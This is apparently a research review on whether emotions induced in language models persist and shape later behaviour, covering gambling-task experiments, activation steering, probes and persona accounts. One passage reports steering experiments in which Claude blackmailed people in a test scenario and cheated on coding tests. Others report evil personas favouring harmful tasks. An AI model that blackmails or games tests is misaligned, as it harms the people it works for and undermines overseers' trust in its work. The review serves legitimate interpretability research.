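*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* tested language models on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player starts with a loan of 2,000 points and makes 100 choices among four decks of cards. Two decks give 100 points a draw but lose points overall because of large penalties. The other two give only 50 but are profitable in the long run. In the human study on which the paper based its experiment, happy people's results improved sharply early in the game, while sad people's improved more gradually.

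The emotions came from imagined scenes of about 100 words, like those the models had rated for valence and arousal. In one angry scene, a friend loses a job to somebody less deserving. The scene appeared in the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?", just before the rules of the game.

Four models played in three agent designs, which differ in how the model keeps track of the game. A Query agent sees a list of past outcomes, a ReAct agent writes brief reasoning before each choice, and a Reflexion agent revises a short set of lessons as it plays. Each setup ran with 18 random seeds, and the angry and neutral games had matching payoffs.

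The score for a block of 20 rounds was the number of good choices minus the number of bad ones. The researchers compared anger with the neutral condition on four measures, including profit, in all 12 combinations of model and agent. Two of the 48 comparisons were statistically significant, which is no more than the about 2.4 expected by chance.

The experiment could still have missed modest effects. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, anger had to change a Reflexion agent's block score by 6.1 to 8.0 points, depending on the model. Switching one choice from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by two points, so anger would have had to alter three or four choices out of 20. The tests with Query and ReAct agents were more sensitive, and for some models a change of one or two choices would have been enough.

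Anger had clearer effects on how some agents searched. The measure of when an agent committed to a strategy was the round in which it first began a run of three identical choices. With the Query design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B commit about 11 rounds earlier, but it made GPT-oss-20b commit later. Both effects were large (1.29 and 0.85 standard deviations). Anger also reduced the number of different decks that the two Qwen models tried in the first ten rounds, while GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B tended to try more.

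The Qwen2.5-7B result is unlikely to be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.0003, and multiplying by 12 to correct for all the combinations raises it only to 0.0036. The researchers turned to such measures after finding no general pattern, but a result this strong can remain significant even after correction for many more tests.

Anger may not have caused this, though. The angry games also had a first-person story in the context window throughout, while the neutral games had no scene of similar length. The experiments on social bias had already shown that a neutral paragraph can change a model's answers as much as an anxious one.

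Research on anger and rules of thumb in people would roughly predict early commitment, but not later commitment. Because the effects go in both directions, they are also hard to connect with the finding that anxious GPT-3.5 explored more in a two-option game. A shared, humanlike state should affect different models similarly, unless the models usually play differently. The account by Huntsinger and colleagues allows for that exception, but it is unclear how anger fits into it, because anger is unpleasant yet often makes people rely on their first inclination.

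The researchers also fitted a formula to the choices of GPT-oss-20b in the Reflexion design. It makes the probability of choosing a deck proportional to

*e*^(βμ + γσ),

where μ is the deck's average result so far and σ is the agent's uncertainty about it, equal to 1/√(*n* + 1) after *n* draws. An untried deck has an uncertainty of 1, which falls to 0.5 after three draws. A high β means that the agent follows what it has learned about payoffs, and a high γ means that it prefers unfamiliar decks. This is a useful way to measure style, because two agents with the same score can have different values of β and γ.

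Anger seemed to lower β around rounds 21 to 30 and raise γ between rounds 20 and 40, which suggests more exploration and less use of past results. But when the same agent had started badly, it was slower to switch to good decks under anger. The researchers present the changes in β and γ as tentative, and it is not obvious how to describe these results as one angry style.

### Steering valence, arousal and dominance

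Larger changes in style appear when researchers strengthen emotion representations directly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the emotional features, they gave the model the same task with different emotion labels and looked for the features whose activity changed most. They then adjusted those features on a scale from −10 to 10 while the model worked.

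The model acted as an agent that planned a task, decided whether to revise the plan and carried it out. Compared with the neutral setting, a valence of −3 increased the proportion of workable plans by 33.2 percent. A valence of +6 made the agent revise its plans 23.2 percent less often, and an arousal of +3 made it do so 46.0 percent less often. Carrying out the plan changed least. Happier settings made the agent more inclined to continue with its first plan, which fits the idea that mood acts as a go-ahead signal. But the relationship was not linear, and extreme settings in either direction often reduced performance.

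Sun and colleagues tested whether steering arbitrary features had similar effects. On logic questions, changing valence moved accuracy by up to 34.1 percent of its average, while changing randomly chosen features moved it by 3.4 percent. This is better evidence that emotion matters than Lin and colleagues obtained in their economic games, where random directions shifted choices as much as emotional ones. But the test covered only accuracy on logic questions, so it does not show that the changes in planning were specific to emotion.

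The experiment shows that representations related to emotion can alter how a model works. But as in Fan's experiment, the steering continued throughout the task, so the result does not show that an earlier story would have the same effect. The emotion labels also complicate the result, because a feature that responds to being told to be angry may represent the instruction to behave like an angry person, along with what the model has learned about how such people behave.

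### Learning that angry people are rash

A change in how a model processes a task is weaker evidence of an affective state if the model could have learned that behavior from text. Training text describes how emotional people act as well as how they talk. Angry characters make rash decisions, for example, and anxious ones check things repeatedly. A model could therefore commit early to a deck because it associates anger with haste, much as it associates "crash" with "loss", or because it is imitating the angry narrator. Learned content about emotion could produce this change even though priming by vocabulary alone would not.

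One way to separate emotion from learned content is to vary a character's emotion and manner independently. A researcher could write two stories about an accountant who checks every figure twice and two about a shopper who buys the first coat she sees, making the character furious in one story of each pair and contented in the other. If the model hurries through an unrelated task only after reading about the shoppers, it is copying their manner. If it also hurries after reading about the furious accountant but not the contented one, it cannot have copied the haste from the story, though it might still be applying a general stereotype of angry people.

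Researchers can reduce the influence of such stereotypes by measuring effects that people rarely write about. Novelists often describe sad people as moving slowly or losing interest in things, but they are unlikely to mention that sadness makes "bread" a weaker prime for "butter". Some psychology papers in the training data do describe this effect, but to imitate it, a model would have to apply their findings to its own word probabilities.

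The reversals that Huntsinger and colleagues predict would be even harder to explain with a stereotype. To test for them, the model could complete a series of unemotional tasks that call for either broad summaries or close attention to detail, and then read a sad story. If it has learned that sad people notice details, the story should make it more attentive to detail in both cases. If sadness instead works as a stop signal, the story should move the model away from whichever style it has just practiced. This shift would have to be larger than the shift after a neutral story, because any interruption might weaken a habit.

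An easier check is to ask the same model, in a fresh conversation, how an angry person would play the gambling game. If Qwen2.5-7B's answer is that angry people settle on a deck quickly, and GPT-oss-20b's is that they keep switching, the opposite effects of anger on the two models could come from what each has learned about angry people.

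## Whether the effect survives neutral material in between

An affective state, by definition, outlasts its cause. An experimenter could therefore put several pages about baking bread between the icy-bridge story and the restaurant question, then check whether the story still raises the model's estimate. Psychologists use delays like this to distinguish moods from primed concepts. Delays are less informative with a language model, because the story is still in the context window when the model answers.

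### How long priming and moods last in people

In most word-priming experiments, the target follows the prime within about a second. In 1992, Steve Joordens and Derek Besner put one unrelated word between the prime and the target and had people read the target aloud. In 1997, Suzanna Becker and colleagues put up to eight items in between and had people make a judgment about the target's meaning.

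Other researchers primed concepts of personality traits. In 1979, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many of them about hostile acts, and then judge an ambiguously described man called Donald immediately, an hour later or a day later. In 1985, Tory Higgins, John Bargh and Wendy Lombardi primed two competing descriptions of the same behavior, one more often and the other more recently.

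In 1976, Alice Isen and colleagues studied how long a good mood lasts by giving people free stationery at home. Within the next 20 minutes, a caller pretending to have reached a wrong number asked them for a favor. Bargh and colleagues studied goals in 2001 by priming people with words about achievement and making some of them wait before doing word puzzles.

| Induction | Delay or material in between | Reported result |
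|---|---|---|
| Related word, target read aloud | One unrelated word | Priming remained |
| Related word, target judged for meaning | Up to eight items | Priming remained |
| Sentences about hostility | One day | Weaker, but still present |
| Two competing descriptions | 15 seconds or two minutes | The recent one won at 15 seconds, the frequent one at two minutes |
| Small gift | Up to 20 minutes | More helping at first, none extra by the end |
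| Words about achievement | Five minutes | Stronger than with no delay |

These results are weak evidence that ideas about hostility can outlast a good mood by most of a day, because 22 laboratories that repeated the hostility experiment in 2018 could barely detect the effect even without a delay. Across 5,610 people, the sentences raised Donald's hostility rating by only 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with about three points in the original experiment. It is probably not worth testing whether such a small effect lasts a day.

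Moods have no standard duration either. Emotional episodes in daily life last from seconds to hours or longer, so the 20 minutes in the stationery study is specific to a mild mood from a small gift.

Jens Förster, Nira Liberman and Ronald Friedman argued in 2007 that a goal stays active until the person satisfies it, while other concepts just fade. The puzzle experiment fits this claim, but Christine Harris and colleagues found no effect of achievement words in 2013, either immediately (98 people) or after five minutes (66 people). Their samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

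The claim still suggests a useful control for experiments on models. If the icy-bridge story stops with the car hanging over the edge, it leaves a problem unsolved, and that might be why it keeps influencing the model. A researcher could add an ending in which the driver dies. This ending should weaken the story's effect on the restaurant estimate if the effect persists because the problem is unsolved, but not if it persists because the story is unpleasant.

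### When a choice outlasts the feeling

An emotion can influence behavior after it has passed. In a 2009 study, Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely made people angry or happy and then gave them an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. Angry people rejected it more often, and they still rejected more unfair offers when they played again after the anger had faded. Andrade and Ariely suggest that people remembered their first choice and stayed consistent with it, without realizing that an unrelated emotion had influenced it.

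A language model's first choice stays in the text, so the model doesn't have to remember it. If it gives a restaurant chain a 38 percent chance of losing money and the user then asks about a hotel chain, the first figure can influence the second even if the accident has no further effect.

*Old Habits Die Hard* tested three open models in conversations built from one set of potentially harmful requests. The models refused about 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent of the time after a turn without one. Some of that difference comes from the requests themselves, because the researchers had placed similar ones next to each other. Carryover was weaker when they shuffled the order, but shuffling also separates requests that deserve the same answer, so it is unclear how much a change of topic alone weakens carryover.

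A test of emotional spillover should not ask the model for any judgments between the story and the final question. Otherwise, the story's effect may last through only one page of neutral text but seem to last through ten, because the model's earlier answers influence its final one.

### Distance and competition

Waiting has no effect on a language model, which processes the same words whether a user returns to a conversation after ten seconds or ten weeks. However, text added between a story and a later question can weaken the story's influence by moving it further from the question or by competing with it.

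Distance matters partly because attention weights add up to one. Suppose a 300-token story makes up half of a 600-token conversation, and every token matches the current query equally well. The story then receives half the attention. After another 5,400 tokens about bread, it receives 300/6,000, or 5 percent. But the weights grow exponentially with the match between query and key. If the restaurant question makes each story token count 20 times as much as a token about bread, the story's share is

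(20 × 300) / (20 × 300 + 5,700) = 51 percent.

Attention can thus fully restore an old passage's influence, and a fading mood has no close parallel to this. Real models have many attention heads and some positional biases, so the decline won't follow this formula exactly.

Competing information can affect recall even when distance does not. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists that repeatedly gave new values to 46 categories. "Visual art", for example, might be "impressionism" at first and "baroque" later. The models then had to give either the first or the latest value for each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both. With 300, it was 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest.

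The latest values were closest to the question, so distance cannot explain why the models recalled them so poorly. Earlier values from the same category made up 56 percent of the errors on latest values. In people, new material usually disrupts old memories more than the reverse. The imbalance varied widely between models. It was tiny in Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's o1 was the best at recalling first values but ranked 35th at recalling the latest.

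Asking a model to forget may not help much. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), instructions to forget earlier information or focus on recent updates improved performance only slightly on a similar task.

An early accident story might therefore influence a model more than its position suggests. But the values in these lists compete because they are possible answers to the same question, whereas a bread recipe offers no alternative to the story's gloomy view of risk. A calm text might offer one, which could explain why relaxation exercises lowered GPT-4's anxiety scores while a vacuum cleaner manual of similar length did not. Tests of persistence should use neutral material like the manual, because a cheerful or soothing text would be a second emotion induction.

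### Traces that a probe can read

Researchers can also look for the emotion in the model's activations as it processes later text. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) had Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B reply to Reddit-style messages that expressed one of six emotions or none. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the message's emotion from the model's activations at a single point in its reply. They could still detect the emotion up to 400 tokens in. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner.

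Zhang and Zhong suggest that this pattern, which resembles a lingering bad mood, may come from the model's own replies. A model tends to answer an angry or frightened user with a long, soothing or explanatory reply, while a happy user gets a brief "I am glad to hear that!" before the model moves on. The probe may be detecting the sympathetic reply, which is not neutral material, rather than a state left over from the user's message.

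The messages also differed in length, with a median of 12 words for surprised ones and 27 for sad ones, so the induction was weaker for some emotions. The labels came from another language model and contain errors. One published example labeled as sadness reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" Zhang and Zhong say their curves show a detectable signal, not that the model feels anything.

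Keeping the later words identical removes the first problem. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message about a marriage that had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the later layers, the "happy" representation differed between the two versions at the start of the shared sentence. The difference persisted at a low level, then became much larger just before Claude's reply. The emotional context was apparently most active where it was relevant to choosing a response. However, the shared sentence was still related to the marriage.

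Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues whose opening gave a character one of 15 emotions. The probe identified the emotion correctly 71 percent of the time when the character expressed it naturally. When the character discussed a neutral topic without expressing the emotion, accuracy fell to 39 percent, far above the 7 percent expected from guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little recognizable emotion, so the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

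According to Berg and Kaiser, an April 2026 study by Scott Sauers and colleagues, *Persistence and introspection of emotion features*, found that brief steering left emotion-related traces in a model's activations hundreds of tokens later. In Berg and Kaiser's own experiments, most models' choices still shifted after the steering stopped, so at least some hidden traces affect behavior.

A successful probe alone does not establish such an effect, because a probe might also recover whether the bridge was made of steel, which nobody would expect to change the restaurant estimate. A failed probe doesn't rule out the story's influence either, because the model could retrieve the story from the cache when the question arrives.

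### A filler experiment

To connect the trace with behavior, researchers need to measure both in the same conversations. Each conversation would begin with either the accident story or an equally long story about a safe crossing, followed by 0, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 tokens of neutral filler and then the restaurant question. The filler would be written in advance and be identical after both stories. Researchers would need several pairs of stories and several fillers, because a single filler might keep the idea of failure active, for example if it is a recipe that mentions a burnt loaf.

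For each filler length *n*, the researchers would record two differences between the accident and safe-crossing conversations. *T*(*n*) is the difference in the emotion representation, measured both at the end of the filler and just before the answer. *B*(*n*) is the difference in the log-odds the model assigns to a loss.

| Trace at end of filler | Trace just before answer | Shift in answer | Likely interpretation |
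|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | A continuous signal may affect the answer |
| Absent | Present | Present | The model may retrieve the emotion when the question arrives |
| Present | Present | Absent | The emotion is readable but does not affect this answer |
| Absent | Absent | Present | The influence takes a form that the probe misses |

The safe-crossing story is needed at every length because long conversations can change answers even without emotion. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) uses a similar control in a study of premature decisions. One condition gives all the facts in a single message, a second spreads them over several turns, and a third adds expressions of distress to those turns. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of length, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of emotion.

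Even if *T* and *B* shrink together, the trace may not cause the shift, because a weaker memory of the story would reduce both. The researchers could test this by removing the emotion direction from the activations while the model processes the question. They would replace each activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, where *v* is the emotion direction scaled to length one. The trace contributes to the shift if removing this direction reduces *B* more than removing a random direction does.

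Even a long-lasting effect would not distinguish an affective state from semantic priming, because the model can still attend to the story's words. The experiment also needs an unemotional story, such as one about a yellow house, and a later question whose answer is affected by mentions of yellow. Suppose 3,000 tokens of filler reduce the yellow story's effect from 0.8 to 0.2 in log-odds, but reduce the effect of a story about an accident only from 0.4 to 0.3. The emotional effect would have kept 75 percent of its strength, and the color effect 25 percent. A difference like this across many stories would suggest that emotion persists differently from other content, though the accident may simply be more relevant to a question about risk.

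How a model recovers could provide further evidence. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave agents an external mood variable with inertia, so that it changed gradually from turn to turn. Unlike agents without the variable, these agents recovered slowly after an upset, and their behavior depended on the order of earlier events. With too much inertia, they failed to recover before the dialogue ended, even after a reconciliation. If an ordinary model were similarly slow to recover after good news, that would look more like a mood than an effect that simply faded with distance.

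### Deleting or summarizing the story

Deletion is a stricter test than distance because the model can no longer attend to the story. Many agents do something similar when a conversation becomes too long. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the software has the model summarize the history and then replaces it with the summary. Some systems keep the latest exchange word for word, but *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the summary is the agent's only record of the part it replaces. That summary is also the starting point for the next one.

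The default prompt in *CompAct-Bench* (2026) includes instructions to preserve key facts, decisions, tool results and anything else the model needs to continue, but it doesn't mention tone. A summary might therefore omit the frightening story but keep a decision that the story influenced, such as rejecting the restaurant investment. That decision could then affect later work, much as an angry person's first choice affected later choices in Andrade and Ariely's experiment.

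To test this, researchers would have the model read one of the two stories and make a first judgment, such as whether to invest in the restaurants. They would then create three versions of the conversation: one complete, one with only the story deleted, and one with everything replaced by a summary. In each version, the model would answer a new question about hotels. Similarly, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) inserts side constraints into conversations and tests whether models still follow them after compaction.

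The researchers can delete the accident story and have the model process the remaining text again. If the accident still affects the hotel estimate, the influence must come from the first judgment, and replacing that judgment with one from a safe-crossing conversation should remove it. This test would be pointless with prewritten filler in place of the judgment, because the two conversations would be identical once the stories were deleted.

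Researchers can learn more from the filler by deleting only the story's entries from the KV cache. This would leave the entries for the bread recipe, which the model computed with the story in context. If the accident still changed the restaurant estimate, its influence would have to come from the recipe's stored activations, since the model could no longer attend to the story or any gloomy words.

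## Staying in character as a third explanation

A model that has just written as a frightened driver may answer the restaurant question as that driver would. The effect would then last as long as the model stayed in character, and explaining it would require neither activated concepts nor a mood.

### How a model settles on a speaker

People who write in a panic rarely become calm when they change the subject. A model trained to predict human text therefore learns to infer what sort of person is writing and to continue as that person would. After an anxious first-person passage, the most likely continuation is something an anxious person would say, even if the next question is about money.

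Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give the best-known version of this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that a chatbot plays a character that its developers sketch in an opening text, and that the conversation then extends or overwrites the sketch. A user can therefore change the character without meaning to. They compare the model to an improvising performer because it never commits to one character but narrows down a range of them as the text grows. For example, a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of 20 questions does not choose one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

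Applied to the restaurant question, this means that the model's average estimate is

*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …,

where *w* is the probability the model gives to each possible speaker and *e* is the estimate that speaker would give. Suppose the assistant would say 30 percent and the driver 50 percent. If the story leaves a probability of 0.6 on the assistant and 0.4 on the driver, the average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50, or 38 percent.

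If the model picks one speaker each time, a hundred regenerated answers should form two groups, near 30 and near 50. Priming should instead shift the whole set of answers upward. But a single group would not rule out the persona account, because the model might write as a blend of the two speakers.

Shanahan and colleagues mainly described models that had not yet been trained to be assistants. In 2026, Sam Marks and two colleagues at Anthropic updated the idea with the persona selection model. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

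This makes it less obvious that the persona account explains spillover. A chatbot that writes a story on request is an assistant writing a story, and it could drop the character afterwards. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes such shallow roles from the deeper personas that a model can settle into. It cites work in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model drawn deeply into the part did not. If the driver is only a shallow role, the persona account can explain the 38 percent only if part of that role persists after the story ends.

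### Where the character is stored

Researchers can find a direction for a character trait, called a persona vector, much as they find one for an emotion. They compare text in which the model displays the trait with text in which it suppresses it. In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions as 275 different characters. In one model, just four directions explained 70 percent of the variation between characters. In all three, the most important direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon.

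In one of their conversations, a user gradually drew Qwen3-32B away from the assistant's end of this axis until it said it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin used the same conversation to study how such a character persists from one turn to the next. They first held the model at the assistant's end while it wrote its replies. This barely changed its position on the axis while it processed the user's messages, so the character was apparently inactive at those points.

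Without changing the conversation's text, they then edited the KV cache to shift the stored activations for the model's earlier replies toward the assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". On 12 other questions, the average score for the conscious character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

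These experiments used only one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. But the results complicate the comparison with an affective state. If a persona can carry over through the hidden-state channel, then an effect of stored activations on later answers is not specific to emotion. A character can also persist without being active at every word, so an emotion signal that does the same doesn't favor either explanation.

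A change of character can also change what the model treats as good. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict from its activations how much it favored each task. When the model wrote as its default assistant, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When the model played an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. The scores did not reverse for a probe on a separate model that only encoded the text of the same conversations, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

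The direction also affected choices. When Gilg and colleagues added it to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, the chance of choosing the first task rose to about 95 percent on average across six characters, compared with 5 percent when they did the opposite. In the default assistant, a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Gemma therefore seems to reuse some of its representation of "good" for whichever character it is playing. This could explain broad spillover without assuming a mood, because a change of character changes preferences on every topic at once. But the sharing has limits. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the default assistant predicted almost nothing about a version that further training had turned into a sadist, and steering did not control choices in that model as it did in Gemma.

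### Whose emotion Claude represents

A study of emotion by Sofroniew and colleagues bears directly on whether emotion in a model belongs to a character. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, about 205,000 in all. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. To get one vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations for its stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in neutral text.

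The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, increased the activity of the "terrified" vector in later layers. The vector's activity rose with the danger, even though the user was cheerful.

The researchers then steered Claude in the blackmail scenario and in coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The table gives results for one version of each, with steering at 5 percent of the typical size of the activations. The blackmail results come from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final one too often identified the scenario as a test.

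| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, while steering away from "nervous" increased it, so a generally good or bad mood cannot explain the blackmail results. The effects look more like what particular characters would do. At high strength, the "angry" vector made Claude reveal the affair to the whole company, as an enraged person in a novel might, even though doing so gave up its leverage.

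Role-play explains one result less well. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating even when Claude's writing showed no sign of desperation. If Claude were playing a desperate character, the desperation would normally show in its writing. A character could hide it, as people do, but the emotion clearly affected more than the tone of the writing.

To find out whose emotions Claude represents, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an AI had independently chosen emotions. They computed vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the AI was speaking, as were the vectors for the other party's emotion. But the vectors for the current speaker's fear and the other party's fear pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names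 gave similar vectors. Claude therefore appears to represent "the speaker's fear" and "the other person's fear", with no separate representation of its own fear, though the researchers can't rule out one that they missed.

When the user just said hello, steering with the "speaker is afraid" vector made Claude write that it didn't know what to do, while steering with the "other speaker is afraid" vector made it tell the user, "You're safe."

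The emotions also change with the speaker. Across eight prompts, vector activity during Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with activity just before the reply, but at 0.59 with activity at the end of the user's message. If a text describes a calm person and a frightened one, the "afraid" vector becomes active again when a later word refers to the frightened one. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a constant emotion signal and did not find one. Based on these results, they say that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current text and not a lasting mood.

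An author writing several characters would need to track emotions this way. The ability also seems to arise before assistant training, since *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotion as well in models without that training as in models with it. But none of this shows that the driver's fear passes to the assistant. If Claude tracks emotions separately for each speaker, the fear should stay with the driver unless Claude treats the driver and the assistant as the same person.

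### Telling a character from a primed concept

Priming predicts the largest shifts on topics close to the story's content, while the persona account predicts answers consistent with one person's character. These predictions can conflict. For example, a veteran rescue diver might calmly describe a fatal accident in one story, while a nervous guest panics at a birthday party full of balloons and cake in another. The diver's story should raise the restaurant estimate more if vocabulary drives the effect, but the guest's story should raise it more if the model is staying in character.

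When a user is angry, priming should make angry words more likely in the model's reply. In Claude, however, the vector for the other speaker's anger was most similar to the current speaker's "sorry", "guilty" and "docile" vectors (with modest similarities of around 0.34), and steering with it made Claude apologize. A model playing an assistant that a user has just shouted at should therefore be more deferential, not more hostile, in a later, unrelated task. It might accept a false correction, for example.

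A character's non-emotional traits can spread in a similar way. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) measured how much an assigned persona changed choices it should not have affected. Although the models answered seven neutral shopping questions along the way, the unwanted influence was still present in all eight models at the tenth turn. In the one model where it shrank, it was still nine times the threshold for a meaningful effect. An emotional effect that lasts through several neutral turns is therefore no more a sign of a mood than of a persona.

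The kind of material between the emotion induction and the later task may be more informative. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that assigned personas faded faster in dialogues about completing tasks than in dialogues about the persona. If emotional spillover depends on the model staying in character, a series of coding problems should weaken it more than an equally long chat about the driver's favorite breakfast.

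### Changing the speaker

Researchers can distinguish a persona from an affective state by keeping the emotional text and changing who is speaking, for example by rewriting the bridge story with "she" in place of "I". If the model is staying in character as the driver, the third-person version should have much less effect. An affective state could follow either version, since newspaper-style accounts of strangers' deaths changed people's risk estimates.

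Rewriting the story in the third person may also weaken the induction. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that models judged distressing situations as less unpleasant, less unfair and less effortful when they were described in the third person. A cleaner comparison would keep every word of the first-person story and move it from the model's reply to the user's message. The persona account predicts a larger effect when the story is in the model's reply.

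Training can have a similar effect. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models on immediate reactions that stem from a single belief. The models' choices shifted toward that belief, but only if the training presented the reactions as the model's own replies. The shift carried over to other roles, so it was not tied to one character. However, training changes a model's weights, unlike a story in the context window.

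In a second test, the user could ask after the story what an accountant with no connection to the accident would say about the restaurant chain. The gloom should disappear if it belongs to the driver, but it should affect the accountant too if it is a state of the model as a whole. The test also needs the accountant's answer after a story about a safe crossing, because accountants may give cautious estimates anyway. A new speaker could also respond to the driver's distress with reassurance, which might reverse the effect instead of ending it.

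Models can treat a character they have been playing as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) removed a persona from an agent's developer-supplied system instructions but left the earlier conversation in place. After an ordinary greeting, the agent referred to its former persona, "Paul", as a third party. This is close to what a spillover test needs, because the speaker changes while the old text remains available.

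The simplest test is to tell the model that the story is over and that it is the assistant again. But that instruction also points to the source of the emotion, so a model that discounts feelings would respond the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. In one condition, the user would address the assistant by name without mentioning the story. In another, the user would keep talking to the driver but point out that the accident had shaken him. The second condition is imperfect because a realistically played driver might discount his own fear, as a person would.

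Steering is a more direct way to return the model to the assistant character. Lu and colleagues stopped Qwen's claims of consciousness by preventing its activations from moving too far from the assistant's end of the axis. If the same intervention during the restaurant question removed the spillover, the character would be a likely cause. But the axis might also carry emotional tone, so researchers would have to check that the emotion vectors had not changed. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cautions more generally that a persona vector is a direction researchers construct from a chosen contrast and does not mark the boundaries of a mind.

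### Whether a character's fear is a state

Even if changing the speaker ends the effect, someone could still argue that the model was in an affective state that belonged to the driver. A character's fear could meet the functional definition if it had broad effects and the model sustained the character for long enough.

The role-play account gives this reply some unexpected support. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" to warn against attributing beliefs and feelings to it. But if there is no real speaker behind the roles, nobody can dismiss a character's fear by pointing to the real speaker's calm. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign that the characters they tested shared an underlying set of preferences. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does starts to look moot once a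 chatbot can send emails.

The conclusions a speaker test can support therefore depend on what the state is supposed to belong to. Beckmann and Butlin describe one view on which a model's whole conversation is a single candidate mind, whose personality may change along the way, and another on which each persona within the conversation is a separate candidate. A state that belongs to the conversation should survive a change of speaker, while one that belongs to a persona should end when that persona does. They don't choose between these views, but they note a drawback of the second, which is that the new persona can still draw on everything the model stored under the old one.

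Comparing internal mechanisms may not settle the matter either. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) distinguishes the lasting role of the Assistant from temporary role-play, which a question can prompt just by presupposing that the model has feelings. It suggests checking whether the same mechanisms are active when a model plays a sad character on request and when it expresses sadness unprompted. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same emotion vectors active in both cases. This could mean that the Assistant's sadness is also a performance, or that performed sadness works like the Assistant's own.

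Evidence about the emotion's effects would be more useful. *Functional Emotion Without Character* accepts steering as evidence that emotion representations influence output, but not as evidence that they change appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act in a coordinated way. It also argues that an emotion belongs to an agent only if the agent has something at stake, an accumulating history and a self-model that connects this history to lasting values. The driver in a four-paragraph story falls well short of these conditions, but they concern who owns an emotion, and the functional definition used here doesn't require them.

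Researchers could test for coordination by having a model play the driver for fifty turns, then measuring several things at once, such as its risk estimates, its memory for threatening details and how strongly unrelated words prime each other. If only the answers that readers would expect of a frightened driver change, the model is probably just portraying him well. If the less familiar measures also change, and weakening the "afraid" vector reverses all the changes together, the driver's fear functions as an affective state.

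Calling a character's fear an affective state adds little when the character appears in only one short story, but the Assistant usually speaks throughout a conversation. If a bank's assistant starts writing as an upset assistant after hours of distressed customers, it is still in its normal role, so telling it to return to that role may not help.

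## Holding the words fixed and changing only the hidden state

If a bank's assistant turns gloomy after hours of distressed customers, their messages are still in its context window when it assesses the next loan, so the words alone could explain the gloom. Swapping the distressed messages for cheerful ones can't rule this out, because it changes the words along with any state they produced. Berg and Kaiser avoided this problem by steering models' activations and then comparing conversations that had identical words but different caches.

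### A choice between two zones

Berg and Kaiser told a model that it was in a place with a meaningless name, such as "Zone K7", and asked it for a few sentences about its present experience there. The model visited each of two zones six times, in mixed order. The researchers picked one zone at random and steered the model toward pleasant or unpleasant valence during every visit there, but did not steer it in the other zone. At the end, with the steering off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in.

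Claude wrote short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. The activations for the two sets were then contrasted to find a direction for valence.

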